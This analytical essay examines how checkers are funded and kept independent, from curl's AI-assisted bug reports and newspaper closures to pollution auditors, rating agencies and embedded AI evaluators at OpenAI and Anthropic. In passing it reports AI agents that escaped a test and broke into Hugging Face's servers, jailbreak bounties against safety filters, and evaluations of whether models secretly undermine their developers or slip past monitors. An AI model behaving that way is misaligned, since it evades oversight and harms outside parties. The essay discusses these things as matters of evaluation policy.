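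Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that the false reports were no longer a problem, although almost every report now involved AI. About 15% to 16% of reports described confirmed vulnerabilities, according to daily.dev's summary. Asked what the project had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

Better reports still took time to check. By late May the project was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg, quoted in Willison (2026). In July the project suspended reporting to relieve the team. About ten reports arrived each day for several days in October, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. If each report took four hours of work in total, each member of a team of seven would have spent almost six hours a day checking them.

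Since 26 October, the curl team has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026) says in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that over 90% of recent submissions fell below high severity. Attackers can now read about minor flaws before the project fixes them, but the maintainers no longer have to do all the checking themselves.

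Companies now look for flaws in curl without a bounty. In November, after a curl maintainer enrolled the project in a free Anthropic service, the service sent it 45 claimed vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that five were real vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs and one was completely wrong. The fix proposed for the last one would have created the vulnerability described in the report.

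The security company AISLE did better by its own account, reporting that curl judged 28 of the 29 findings it submitted in August valid (AISLE, 2026). Stenberg credited the company's skilled staff as well as its AI. The two results are not directly comparable because Anthropic's scan came after curl had fixed many of the flaws that AISLE found. But a company that wants publicity has a reason to check its findings before submitting them, unlike a person with nothing to lose.

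### Paying people to check papers and AI systems

A bounty paid only for errors can also attract too few checkers. If one paper in ten contains an error worth 2,500 Swiss francs, a reviewer working only for the reward can expect an average of 250 francs per paper for what may be weeks of work. The ERROR programme, which researchers at the University of Bern started in 2024, pays a base fee of up to 1,000 francs for checking a published paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs depending on how serious the errors are. The programme chooses its reviewers, so it does not receive hundreds of speculative error reports.

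Authors have to agree to the check. They receive 250 francs for helping and another 250 if the reviewer finds no more than minor errors. In May 2024 co-founder Malte Elson wrote in *Nature* that 13 of almost 60 invited groups of authors had accepted, and that the one completed review had found minor errors. These early results are weak evidence of how common errors are, since authors who expect trouble can decline.

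AI developers have offered bounties for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer questions it should refuse. In February 2025 Anthropic challenged the public to get past a filter against questions about chemical weapons. Four people passed all eight levels, and the company paid $55,000. Later that year OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would defeat its safeguards on a set of biology questions, but participants had to sign a confidentiality agreement. Such bounties encourage attempts that might not otherwise happen. They are not independent checks, though, because the developer chooses the claim, judges the result and pays for it.

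### Which AI claims could support a reward

Bounties suit claims that one quick test can refute. For example, running a prompt shows whether it gets past a filter, and Lean's kernel can check a supposed proof of 0 = 1. A machine can reject most bad submissions for these claims, so people who submit guesses do little harm. An outside body could hold the prize money and publish the results, which would take both out of the developer's control.

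Finding errors in the 400 or so mathematics papers that OpenAI released without Lean code would require an arrangement more like ERROR's. Someone who knows the field has to decide whether a gap in the argument is fatal, and such experts have little time. Paying chosen reviewers a fee would take up less of experts' time than offering an open bounty.

Short selling could pay for checks on a listed company whose value depends on one AI product, as in the X-ray example. It offers little money for checking a product that is a small part of a very large company, and none if the developer has no traded shares. Whistleblower awards can reach private companies, but only where a false claim breaks a law that provides for penalties or the recovery of money. An employee who knows that a chatbot is less safe than its maker suggests may therefore not get an award.

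Somebody would have to raise the money for a bounty on a single medical answer worth $2 to each user, which brings back the free-riding problem. A bounty can also reward a counterexample to the claim that a model is safe in general, but if nobody collects it, the reward may have been too small or few people may have tried. Someone who spends a month testing a model and finds nothing wrong has still produced useful information, but she will be paid for it only if her fee does not depend on the result.

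## What happened where local newspapers closed

Unlike a bounty, a newspaper pays its reporters even when they find nothing wrong. Local papers in the United States could afford this because they sold investigations in a bundle with sport, classified advertisements and other things people wanted for their own use. Someone who bought the paper for the football results also helped pay for the reporter at the city council. *Financing dies in darkness* (Gao, Lee and Murphy, 2020) counted articles in papers that later closed. A few years before closing, the average paper published about 150 articles a year mentioning local government and budgets, and about 750 mentioning football.

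Advertisers supplied about 60% of local papers' revenue, according to a figure quoted in *When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022). Craigslist, a website for classified advertisements, then spread across the country and cost local papers $5 billion in advertising between 2000 and 2007, by an estimate that Gao and colleagues cite. Classified advertising had helped pay for investigations, which were still as useful after the papers lost that revenue.

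Having many sources of income also protected reporters, since most advertisers were too small to punish a paper by pulling their ads. A town's largest employer was an exception. Gao and colleagues mention that local papers played down pollution by DuPont, a chemical company that was by far the biggest employer in its area.

### An investigation that cost $216,500

In his book *Democracy's Detectives* (2016), the economist James Hamilton compared the cost of investigations with their value to the public. One of his cases was a series about North Carolina's probation system in the News & Observer, a Raleigh newspaper. Its reporters, Ovaska, Neff and Raynor (2008), found that 580 people had killed while on probation since the start of 2000. Writing in Columbia Journalism Review, Hamilton puts the cost of the ten articles, which took six months, at $216,500. Only 6% of the state's households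 paid for the printed paper, so most people who stood to benefit from safer streets had not paid for the reporting.

Hamilton concludes that each dollar spent on such stories can produce hundreds of dollars in benefits. For this series, a return of $300 per dollar would be $65 million. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, close to the values US agencies use, that equals preventing six or seven killings. About 65 people on probation killed someone each year. Chance alone typically moves a count of that size about eight above or below its average, so a single year's figures could not show whether the reforms had saved that many lives.

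The state might have acted without the newspaper's series, though perhaps later. The killings of two students had already led to calls for reform, and an internal audit and an outside review had found missing files and neglected cases.

Hamilton also picked a case with a large effect. In his wider sample of investigations, 6% led to resignations and just over 1% to new laws. If one investigation in ten achieved what this one may have and the rest achieved nothing, the average return would be $30 per dollar. Even that return would support his view, quoted by Poynter (2016), that investigative reporting "is underprovided in the market". But the estimate depends on what would have happened without the series, which no one can determine from a single case.

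### What lenders charged after a closure

Gao and colleagues studied whether newspaper closures affected interest rates on municipal bonds, which cities, counties and school districts issue to borrow money. They identified 204 counties that had at most three daily papers and lost one between 1996 and 2015. Starting three years after each closure, they compared rates on local bonds with rates in other counties in the same state and year, adjusting for differences in the bonds, such as length and credit rating, and in county population, income and employment.

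Closures raised the rate on new bonds by an average of 5.5 basis points (0.055 percentage points). The increase was 10.6 basis points for bonds repaid from the income of a particular project, such as a hospital. The researchers' headline estimate of $650,000 in added cost per bond issue is based on an increase of 10 basis points on $65 million for ten years. At the average increase of 5.5 basis points, the added cost is about $360,000.

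The counties that lost a paper issued an average of about $125 million of bonds a year, though a few large counties probably pull that average up. An extra 5.5 basis points over ten years would add about $690,000 to the cost of each year's borrowing. That would pay almost ten reporters $70,000 each for a year, but it wouldn't cover the whole cost of a daily newspaper.

Lenders may charge more because officials waste more money when no local paper covers them, or because lenders know less about the borrower. Gao and colleagues found signs of both. The government's share of all wages in the county rose by 1.3 percentage points, which suggests more waste, and the prices of local bonds varied more between trades, which suggests lenders had less information. Interest rates also rose in states where many people used the internet, so online sources do not seem to have replaced the papers.

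Many of these closures were partial. Of the 296 papers that left the data, 68 shut or became part of another paper, 152 cut back to publishing fewer than four days a week, and 59 merged. Leaving out the cutbacks did not significantly change the main results.

### What companies did after a closure

Heese and colleagues studied 33 daily papers that closed outright between 2003 and 2015, and 1,357 nearby sites of listed companies, including factories, shops and mines. They counted the violations that federal agencies penalized at each site in the three years before and after the closure. Violations at these sites rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2% relative to sites elsewhere.

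These percentages can mislead because they come from a log scale. Most sites have no violations in a given year, so the researchers took the logarithm of one plus each number, which makes the result depend heavily on how many sites go from zero violations to one. Suppose an extra 1.5% of sites commit one violation each year, with the typical penalty of $15,000. On the log scale, this would appear as a rise of about 1% in violations and 15% in penalties, almost exactly the published results. Sites averaged 0.16 violations a year, so the actual increase in violations could be closer to 10%, even if violations became no more serious. Heese and colleagues say their results hold with another statistical method, but they do not report its estimates.

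The count included only detected violations. If a smaller share was detected after the newspaper closed, the true increase was larger than the measured one. More frequent inspections would have inflated the measured increase, but the number of workplace safety inspections did not change significantly. Releases of toxic substances also rose, by about 18%.

### Whether a failing economy explains both

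If a county's main factory shuts, the closure may put the local newspaper out of business and also worsen the county's finances. So both teams looked for comparisons in which a failing economy would be unlikely to explain their results.

| Comparison | Borrowing costs | Violations and penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Similar places or sites without a closure | Rates did not rise significantly in neighboring counties of similar size | The increase remained in a comparison with the same company's other sites in the same year |
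| Number of local papers | Rates rose where there had been three papers or fewer, but not where there had been four or more | The increase was concentrated in counties with one paper |
| Trends before or after | Closures did not predict later changes in employment or wages | Sites near a closure did not differ from others in the years before it |

Both teams also studied the arrival of Craigslist, which could ruin a paper without a local recession. Gao and colleagues found that it raised the chance of a closure by about 10 percentage points and interest rates by four to six basis points. The second figure is an average over all the counties Craigslist reached, and only about a tenth of those lost a paper because of it, so it is not directly comparable to their main result, although they treat the two as similar. If closures explain the whole rise, each one raised rates by 44 to 61 basis points,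 more than the 42-point gap between the safest bonds and those just below investment grade. Craigslist probably affected rates in other ways too, for example by forcing surviving papers to dismiss reporters.

The comparisons in the table are more convincing. Owners might still have closed papers because they foresaw local trouble that employment figures did not show, but that foresight would not easily explain why rates stayed level where several other papers remained.

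### Fewer papers and fewer clicks

Closures have continued since these studies. Nearly three US newspapers closed each week over the past year, and 238 counties now have no local source of news, 26 more than a year earlier, according to the latest figures from Northwestern University's Medill School (Local News Initiative, *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss*, 2026). Fortune (2025) reports that the number of papers fell from 7,325 in 2005 to 4,490 in 2025. Half of the 136 papers in the previous year's count of closures belonged to chains of five papers or fewer (Axios, *Independent newspapers disappear as private investment firms take over*, 2025). The estimates from daily papers may not apply to small weeklies.

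Kent Reporter's *When newspapers go, partisanship grows and lies are believed* (2026) describes a study of 2,063 people in 295 counties. Those without a local paper used more partisan sources, and people who used more of these sources were more likely to believe false claims by their own party's politicians. People who prefer partisan news may also be more likely to live in places without a local paper, so this study is weaker evidence of cause than the two studies of closures.

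AI answers now threaten the income that papers earn from online readers. A search engine can repeat what a reporter found without the reader ever seeing the paper's advertisements or subscription offer. The Pew Research Center (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults and found that they clicked on an ordinary search result 8% of the time when an AI summary appeared, against 15% when none did. The gap may exaggerate the effect of the summaries, because they may appear more often for questions with short answers. According to figures from the analytics company Chartbeat, published by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism (2026), Google searches sent about a third fewer visitors to more than 2,500 news sites in November 2025 than a year earlier.

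AI cannot explain the whole decline. Visits to 100 of the largest US newspapers fell by more than 45% in four years, according to Medill figures quoted by the Dreier Roundtable, and that period began before Google added AI summaries to its search results.

### Fact-checkers and their largest customer

Professional fact-checkers never had a bundle to support them. The Duke Reporters' Lab counted about 440 active fact-checking projects worldwide in 2025, slightly fewer than the year before. Surveys by the International Fact-Checking Network, which certifies many of them, show that they depended heavily on grants and on Meta, the owner of Facebook. Meta had paid for checks of posts on its platforms since 2016. It set both the pay and the scope of this work, and it exempted politicians' own posts.

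In January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop paying fact-checkers in the United States and use Community Notes instead. Its American partners lost a major customer that spring, regardless of the quality of their work. The number of fact-checking projects worldwide fell only slightly, but that count doesn't reflect staff cuts at the projects that survived. Comparing the United States with countries where Meta kept paying would not easily separate the effect of losing fact-checkers from the effect of Community Notes, because Meta made both changes together.

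### Who could replace the money, and who could take it away

Charities have replaced some of the lost income. Press Forward, a US nonprofit, has invested nearly $600 million in journalism since 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As local news deserts grow, nonprofit invests nearly $600 million in journalism* (2026). That is about $200 million a year, perhaps a third of what Craigslist cost local papers each year. Donors can withdraw after a story they dislike, and some hesitate to give because others may accuse them of influencing coverage. Press Forward's Chicago chapter therefore pools donations. It divided nearly $1 million from 12 donors among 12 news organizations for reporting on immigration. Pooling made it hard for any donor to punish one outlet, though the fund still chose the subject.

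Charitable money can pay for good investigations. According to Al Bayan, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, the nonprofit Connecticut Mirror and the investigative newsroom ProPublica spent about two years investigating companies that tow and sell people's cars. The state changed its laws, and the series won a 2026 Pulitzer Prize. But new outlets may take years to do what an established paper did. Gao and colleagues found that borrowing costs fell by only one basis point, an insignificant change, in the 42 counties that gained a newspaper.

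Governments could pay for more local reporting, but that could give officials leverage over the reporters who investigate them. Federal cuts now threaten public radio, the only news source in nine counties, according to WTTW's *Local News Deserts Rose to Record Levels* (2025). Officials also set the rules for which papers can carry paid legal notices, a source of income that the Local News Initiative (2025) calls critical to small papers. A tax credit for every reporter's salary would make it harder for officials to punish a particular paper, although a legislature could still repeal the credit.

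Platforms can also retaliate against laws that make them pay for news. After Canada passed such a law in 2023, Google agreed to contribute 100 million Canadian dollars a year, while Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada and paid nothing. A levy on advertising revenue would avoid this problem if platforms owed it whether or not they carried news. An independent board would have to distribute the money to keep the government from gaining the platforms' former power over news outlets.

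AI could reduce the cost of reporting by searching thousands of public records for gaps. A Washington Post investigation of police shootings began when a database specialist noticed such a gap: an FBI report had no figures on justifiable homicides by the local police (Nieman Reports, 2016). Reporters still had to obtain the missing data, and a county without reporters has nobody to follow up on what the AI finds.

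### What carries over to AI claims

The closure studies support paying for checkers who keep working over the long term. Neither study's findings depend on a particular exposé, and the harms appeared in the years after reporters stopped watching. An AI evaluator that tests each new version of a model may influence the model's developer in a similar way, even when most tests find no problems.

The newspaper closures also suggest that losing the last checker does the most damage. If five teams test a popular chatbot, losing one may matter little, but a tool for a rare disease may have only one team testing it. Counting teams can overstate how much independent checking there is, because five evaluators who rely on the same AI judge are less independent than five newsrooms.

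The size of these effects cannot be used to estimate the value of AI evaluators. Reporters can read public records and talk to a factory's workers without the owner's permission, whereas an evaluator may need the developer to grant access. Newspapers also watch how officials and companies behave, which takes different skills from testing a technical claim. Lenders price each county's risk, but chatbot errors have no comparable price. To estimate an evaluator's value in the same way, researchers would need an evaluator that lost its funding for reasons unrelated to the chatbot's errors, and a record of those errors that someone else kept before and after the loss.

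## Auditors paid by those they check, from pollution audits to AI evaluators

Firms often choose and pay their own auditors, an arrangement called client-pays auditing. This avoids free-riding, because a factory that needs an audit to stay open will pay for one. But it also gives the auditor a reason to please the factory. An auditor usually has far fewer customers than a newspaper with hundreds of advertisers, so it is less able to risk offending one.

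### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired a private auditor, who was supposed to measure the pollutants in its smoke and waste water and report them to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly moved 233 of 473 factories to a new system for two years and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

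- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
- Technicians went back to a random sample of factories and repeated some of the readings, which the researchers called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

The technicians also took readings at factories under the old system, so the researchers could tell how often auditors in each group misreported. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke. The technicians found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings were just below the limit, compared with about a fifth of the technicians' readings.

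Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this by about 80%, to roughly 6%. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If pollution levels follow a bell curve, a cut of that size would move the median factory to about the 42nd percentile. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

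Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one. The improvement therefore cannot be explained by the new system having better auditors, and it shows that the old system gave capable auditors a reason to lie.

The experiment cannot show which part of the new system made the difference. Back-checks alone might have been enough, since a repeat measurement could expose a false reading. Or random assignment may have mattered most, because a factory could no longer replace an honest auditor with a lenient one. Testing every combination of the first three parts would have split the factories into eight groups of about 59, too small to detect any but large differences. Comparing the two years does not isolate the effect of the accuracy bonus, which began in the second year, because by then the auditors also had a year's experience of back-checks.

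More inspections alone did much less to reduce pollution. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same researchers, reports a second experiment in Gujarat, in which the regulator inspected randomly chosen factories far more often. Average pollution hardly changed, apparently because the regulator had already been visiting the worst offenders and the extra inspections mostly went to others. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

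### Bond ratings before 2008

Rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Until about 1970 they sold their ratings to investors in printed manuals, but then they began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. White (2010), in *Markets: The Credit Rating Agencies*, suggests that photocopiers were one reason for the change, because an investor could copy a friend's manual instead of buying one. Free-riding by investors may thus have led the agencies to take payment from the companies they rate.

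Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did so in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie 2012) uses this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Between those years, Moody's gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's. Once Standard & Poor's also charged issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise was concentrated among bonds that were likely to bring in larger fees or whose issuers had weaker finances, where an agency had more reason to be generous.

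Ratings can be inflated even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies make independent mistakes, and each has a 10% chance of giving a weak bond the top grade. An issuer of a weak bond that must use one particular agency gets the top grade 10% of the time. If it can ask all three and publish only the best rating, it gets the top grade 27% of the time.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks combined thousands of mortgages into securities and paid agencies to rate them. Scholl argues in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that the agencies had no financial reason to refuse banks the ratings they wanted. A bank that disliked a rating could go to a more compliant competitor, while any penalty for an inaccurate rating was about a decade away and too small to threaten the agency's survival. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in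 2011 that Moody's had downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it gave its top grade in 2006.

That failure was partly due to the agencies' models, which underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once. An agency paid by investors could have made the same mistake. The comparison from the 1970s is better evidence about the effect of who pays, though the differences it showed were much smaller than the errors of 2006.

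### A levy to inspect company auditors

Company audits had a similar problem. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, more than half of it for consulting and other services. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding debts that Andersen had failed to report. In 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit, and required a committee of independent directors to choose the auditor.

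It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors' work. Listed companies and stockbrokers must fund the board through a levy, mostly in proportion to their size, and its budget was about $400 million in 2025. A company cannot withhold its share if it dislikes what the inspectors found. But the levy pays only for the inspections, which resemble the back-checks in Gujarat, and each company still pays its own auditor.

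*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) examines foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. Some of these auditors' governments let PCAOB inspectors in, and others refused. Auditors who could be inspected were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. The governments that refused may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that the prospect of an inspection makes auditors stricter even when the client pays them.

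In 2024 the inspectors still judged that auditors had too little evidence for their opinion in 39% of the audits reviewed, down from 46% a year earlier. Inspectors choose many audits because they seem risky, so the average audit is probably better than this.

### A laboratory for fire insurers

Electric lighting was new in 1893, and insurers worried that it would cause fires at the World's Fair in Chicago. They sent a young engineer, William Merrill, to inspect the wiring. The next year, with insurers' money, he opened a small testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories.

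Like the hospital that would buy the $500 check by itself, the insurers had enough at stake to pay for testing. Suppose they cover 10,000 buildings that use a certain fuse, and a faulty design gives each building a 0.1% chance per year of a fire that costs $5,000. The fault would cost the insurers $50,000 a year on average, far more than a $1,000 test. If the laboratory passed a dangerous fuse to please the manufacturer, the insurers funding the laboratory would pay for the fires.

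The laboratory later charged manufacturers for testing, as rating agencies charge issuers. The difference is that the insurers and building inspectors who relied on its approval could see whether approved products caught fire. Fires were also common enough for a bad test to show up in insurers' records within a few years.

| | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | What the checker risks |
|---|---|---|---|
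| Rating agencies before 2008 | The issuer of the bond | The issuer | Losing the issuer after a low rating |
| US company auditors since 2002 | Independent directors of the company | The company, while a levy funds inspections | Losing the client after a strict audit, or a bad inspection after a lenient one |
| Underwriters Laboratories in its first years | Fire insurers | Fire insurers | Losing the insurers' support after approving a dangerous product |
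| Pollution auditors in Gujarat's new system | Chance | A central pool | A lower fee after a false reading |

### When reputation keeps a paid auditor honest

Defenders of client-pays auditing point out that an auditor's signature is worthless if nobody trusts it. In *Auditor Size and Audit Quality*, DeAngelo (1981) developed this into the argument that an auditor with many clients has more to lose from one dishonest report, so buyers can expect a large firm to be more honest.

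Suppose each client is worth the same future profit to an auditor, and a strict report would lose the auditor one client. A lenient report keeps that client, but all the clients leave if the truth comes out. With *n* clients, leniency is more profitable only if the chance of exposure is below 1/*n*. An auditor with 100 clients therefore expects to earn more by being honest if that chance is above 1%, while for an auditor with three clients it must be above about 33%.

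Clients have left auditors that lost the public's trust. In *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation*, Skinner and Srinivasan (2012) studied ChuoAoyama, a large Japanese auditor involved in a client's accounting fraud. Many of its clients changed auditors before it was clear that the firm would close. Investors rarely sue auditors in Japan, so these clients probably didn't leave for fear of being drawn into a lawsuit. Arthur Andersen also lost clients, but it faced criminal charges as well as a loss of trust.

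But a bad audit harms an auditor's reputation only if someone finds out about it. Before the experiment in Gujarat, nobody repeated the auditors' readings, and a factory owner looking for a lenient auditor may have welcomed a bad reputation. Scholl adds that governments have become reluctant to let another large accounting firm fail because so few are left. An auditor of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of just $745,000.

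This defence seems to fit AI evaluation poorly. Only a few companies develop the most advanced models, so an evaluator that depends on them has few clients to lose. An overlooked danger in a model may also be discovered only years later, or never.

### Where AI evaluators get their money

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers all its outside assessors compensation, in money or free use of its models, though some decline it. The company also promises that no payment depends on the result. This is a useful safeguard, but whether an assessor is hired again can still depend on its last report, as it did for rating agencies.

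Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI systems can do, relies on donors instead. It has funding commitments of about $71 million, compared with the $13.6 million it received in 2024. According to its donation page, METR cannot accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. METR also refused payment when OpenAI asked it to help review an attack in July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face.

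Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, has said the organization struggles to hire enough researchers despite its funding, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Anyone skilled enough for the job could presumably also work for an AI developer, which can pay more.

Donors can have interests too. The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve organizations that has published conditions for independent evaluation. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of its members belong to a network funded by effective altruism, a movement whose donors have given heavily to research on catastrophic risks from AI. He also argues that people move between these groups and the AI industry. For example, a METR board member was a founding adviser of Transluce, another evaluator. Evaluators who share training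 and assumptions may overlook the same risks. Still, such links do not show that any finding is wrong, and donors who fear AI have little reason to want lenient reports.

Requiring evaluators to be independent of the industry can also exclude people with expertise. Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist who has worked on nuclear power and AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that people who know enough to evaluate these systems will probably have had contact with those who build them.

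Vals AI has a more familiar business model, charging developers to test their models on work such as law, finance and programming. Inc. Russia, a business news site, reports that Vals raised $40 million from investors led by Andreessen Horowitz and that its revenue is eight times what it was in 2025. Its co-founder Rayan Krishnan compares the fee to what students pay to sit the SAT, the US university entrance test. The comparison works only if buyers of the models insist on a particular test. Otherwise, a developer with a poor score may be able to pay another company for a test and advertise the better result, which a student normally can't do with the SAT. Vals also keeps its questions secret so that developers can't train models on the answers, which makes the scores more meaningful but the test harder for outsiders to check.

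Some of Vals's customers use its scores to decide which model to buy. If a high-scoring model then performed badly at their work, they would have a reason to stop trusting Vals, so reputation should discipline Vals better than it would an evaluator of rare disasters.

### Insurers and the price of a certificate

Fire insurers created demand for independent checks, and insurers could do the same for AI. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, expects insurers to require independent evaluations before they cover AI companies or businesses that rely heavily on AI. He founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes audits of advanced AI. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that the institute had raised $7.5 million, including money from an AI insurance business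 and from employees of leading AI companies, whose donations METR does not accept.

AVERI and more than 30 outside researchers have proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" that describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Level 1 roughly matches current practice, in which outsiders do limited tests with restricted access. Level 4 would be reliable enough to support a treaty. A buyer who sees only the word "audited" cannot tell the levels apart, so defining them could discourage developers from paying for the weakest audit and advertising it as a strong one.

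An insurer has a reason to demand the right level of verification only for losses it would pay for. If a chatbot gives many patients wrong doses, the insurer will learn from claims which products are dangerous. But an insurer can't pay more than it owns, so it has little reason to spend money on reducing losses beyond that amount, as in a catastrophe that would bankrupt it.

### Evaluators who depend on access

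An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it in other ways. METR said in one report that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, according to NPR. In CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says other evaluators have told her they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in".

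The Hugging Face review shows how this can affect a report that the developer did not pay for. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received more complete records only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after comments from OpenAI, which also redacted nonpublic information. They say that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledge that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents influenced some of what they wrote and redacted.

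Developers can also limit an evaluation by allowing little time for it. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether models could help someone make biological weapons, agreed with OpenAI on five working days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release but received four. The AI Evaluator Forum states in its standard that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio had to reduce the scope of its tests, so its results don't show whether the model poses risks in the areas it left out.

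In Gujarat, the law required factories to admit auditors. Without a similar law, AI developers could turn away evaluators they disliked, even if those evaluators were paid from a central pool.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside his company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Embedded evaluators can follow a model's development instead of testing it briefly before release.

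The two companies and the evaluators then had to agree on what the evaluators could publish. Amodei had said the evaluators should publish key findings without editorial control. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over publications because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

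That would be a change for OpenAI. Contract extracts it published in 2025 required assessors to get its written approval before publishing work based on their tests. METR (2026) stated at the start of its June evaluation of the model GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the text.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks, company computers and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of a company risk report. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the third tier, which has the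 widest access and similar publication rights.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their tasks:

- Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for bad behavior in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind and assess how well the company monitors its models.
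- Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own tests.
- Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside AI models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and correct training.

Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares this arrangement to contract work. The Apollo agreement is closer to an independent check, and Apollo has published the agreement's main terms.

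| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | METR takes no payment from AI companies | OpenAI's general policy is to offer payment, which assessors may decline |
| People | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers |
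| Redaction | Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can object in public | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Publication | No veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices | Two reports, with extra conditions for anything learned from employees |

Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI gives evaluators less access than Altman promised, though he welcomes the work and considers the evaluators credible. OpenAI and Apollo have also specified in advance the four claims Apollo will assess, including that models have not tried to undermine the company during internal use. Apollo could assess these claims well and still miss the most serious problem if it lies outside them. METR has more freedom than Apollo at Anthropic, and can also set its own priorities within the one training run it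 is examining for OpenAI.

Redactions can make a finding much less useful without hiding it. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 tests in which a model misbehaves, and the company's monitors miss 30. If the company redacts the number because it would help attackers, readers learn that the monitors miss some cases but not whether they miss 3% or 30%. Both agreements let the evaluator tell readers that something was removed. This discourages needless redactions, but readers must still trust the evaluator's judgment of how much the missing evidence matters.

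Another condition is that Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The condition protects OpenAI against rumours, but it also lets the company keep an employee's account of a problem out of the report when Apollo has no other evidence.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly fund the work of another evaluator, Accenture, a consulting firm that also has a joint business group with Anthropic to sell AI services. If Accenture displeased Anthropic, it could therefore lose that business as well as its evaluation fee. Accenture does not seem to meet one of Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators, listed in Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*,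 which is to have no financial or operational dependence on the company.

### OpenAI's dismissals

In early October, before it signed these agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its main technical contact for METR's review of the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying that OpenAI told him orally it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, but not what he had done wrong. He says that talking to METR was his job, and believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

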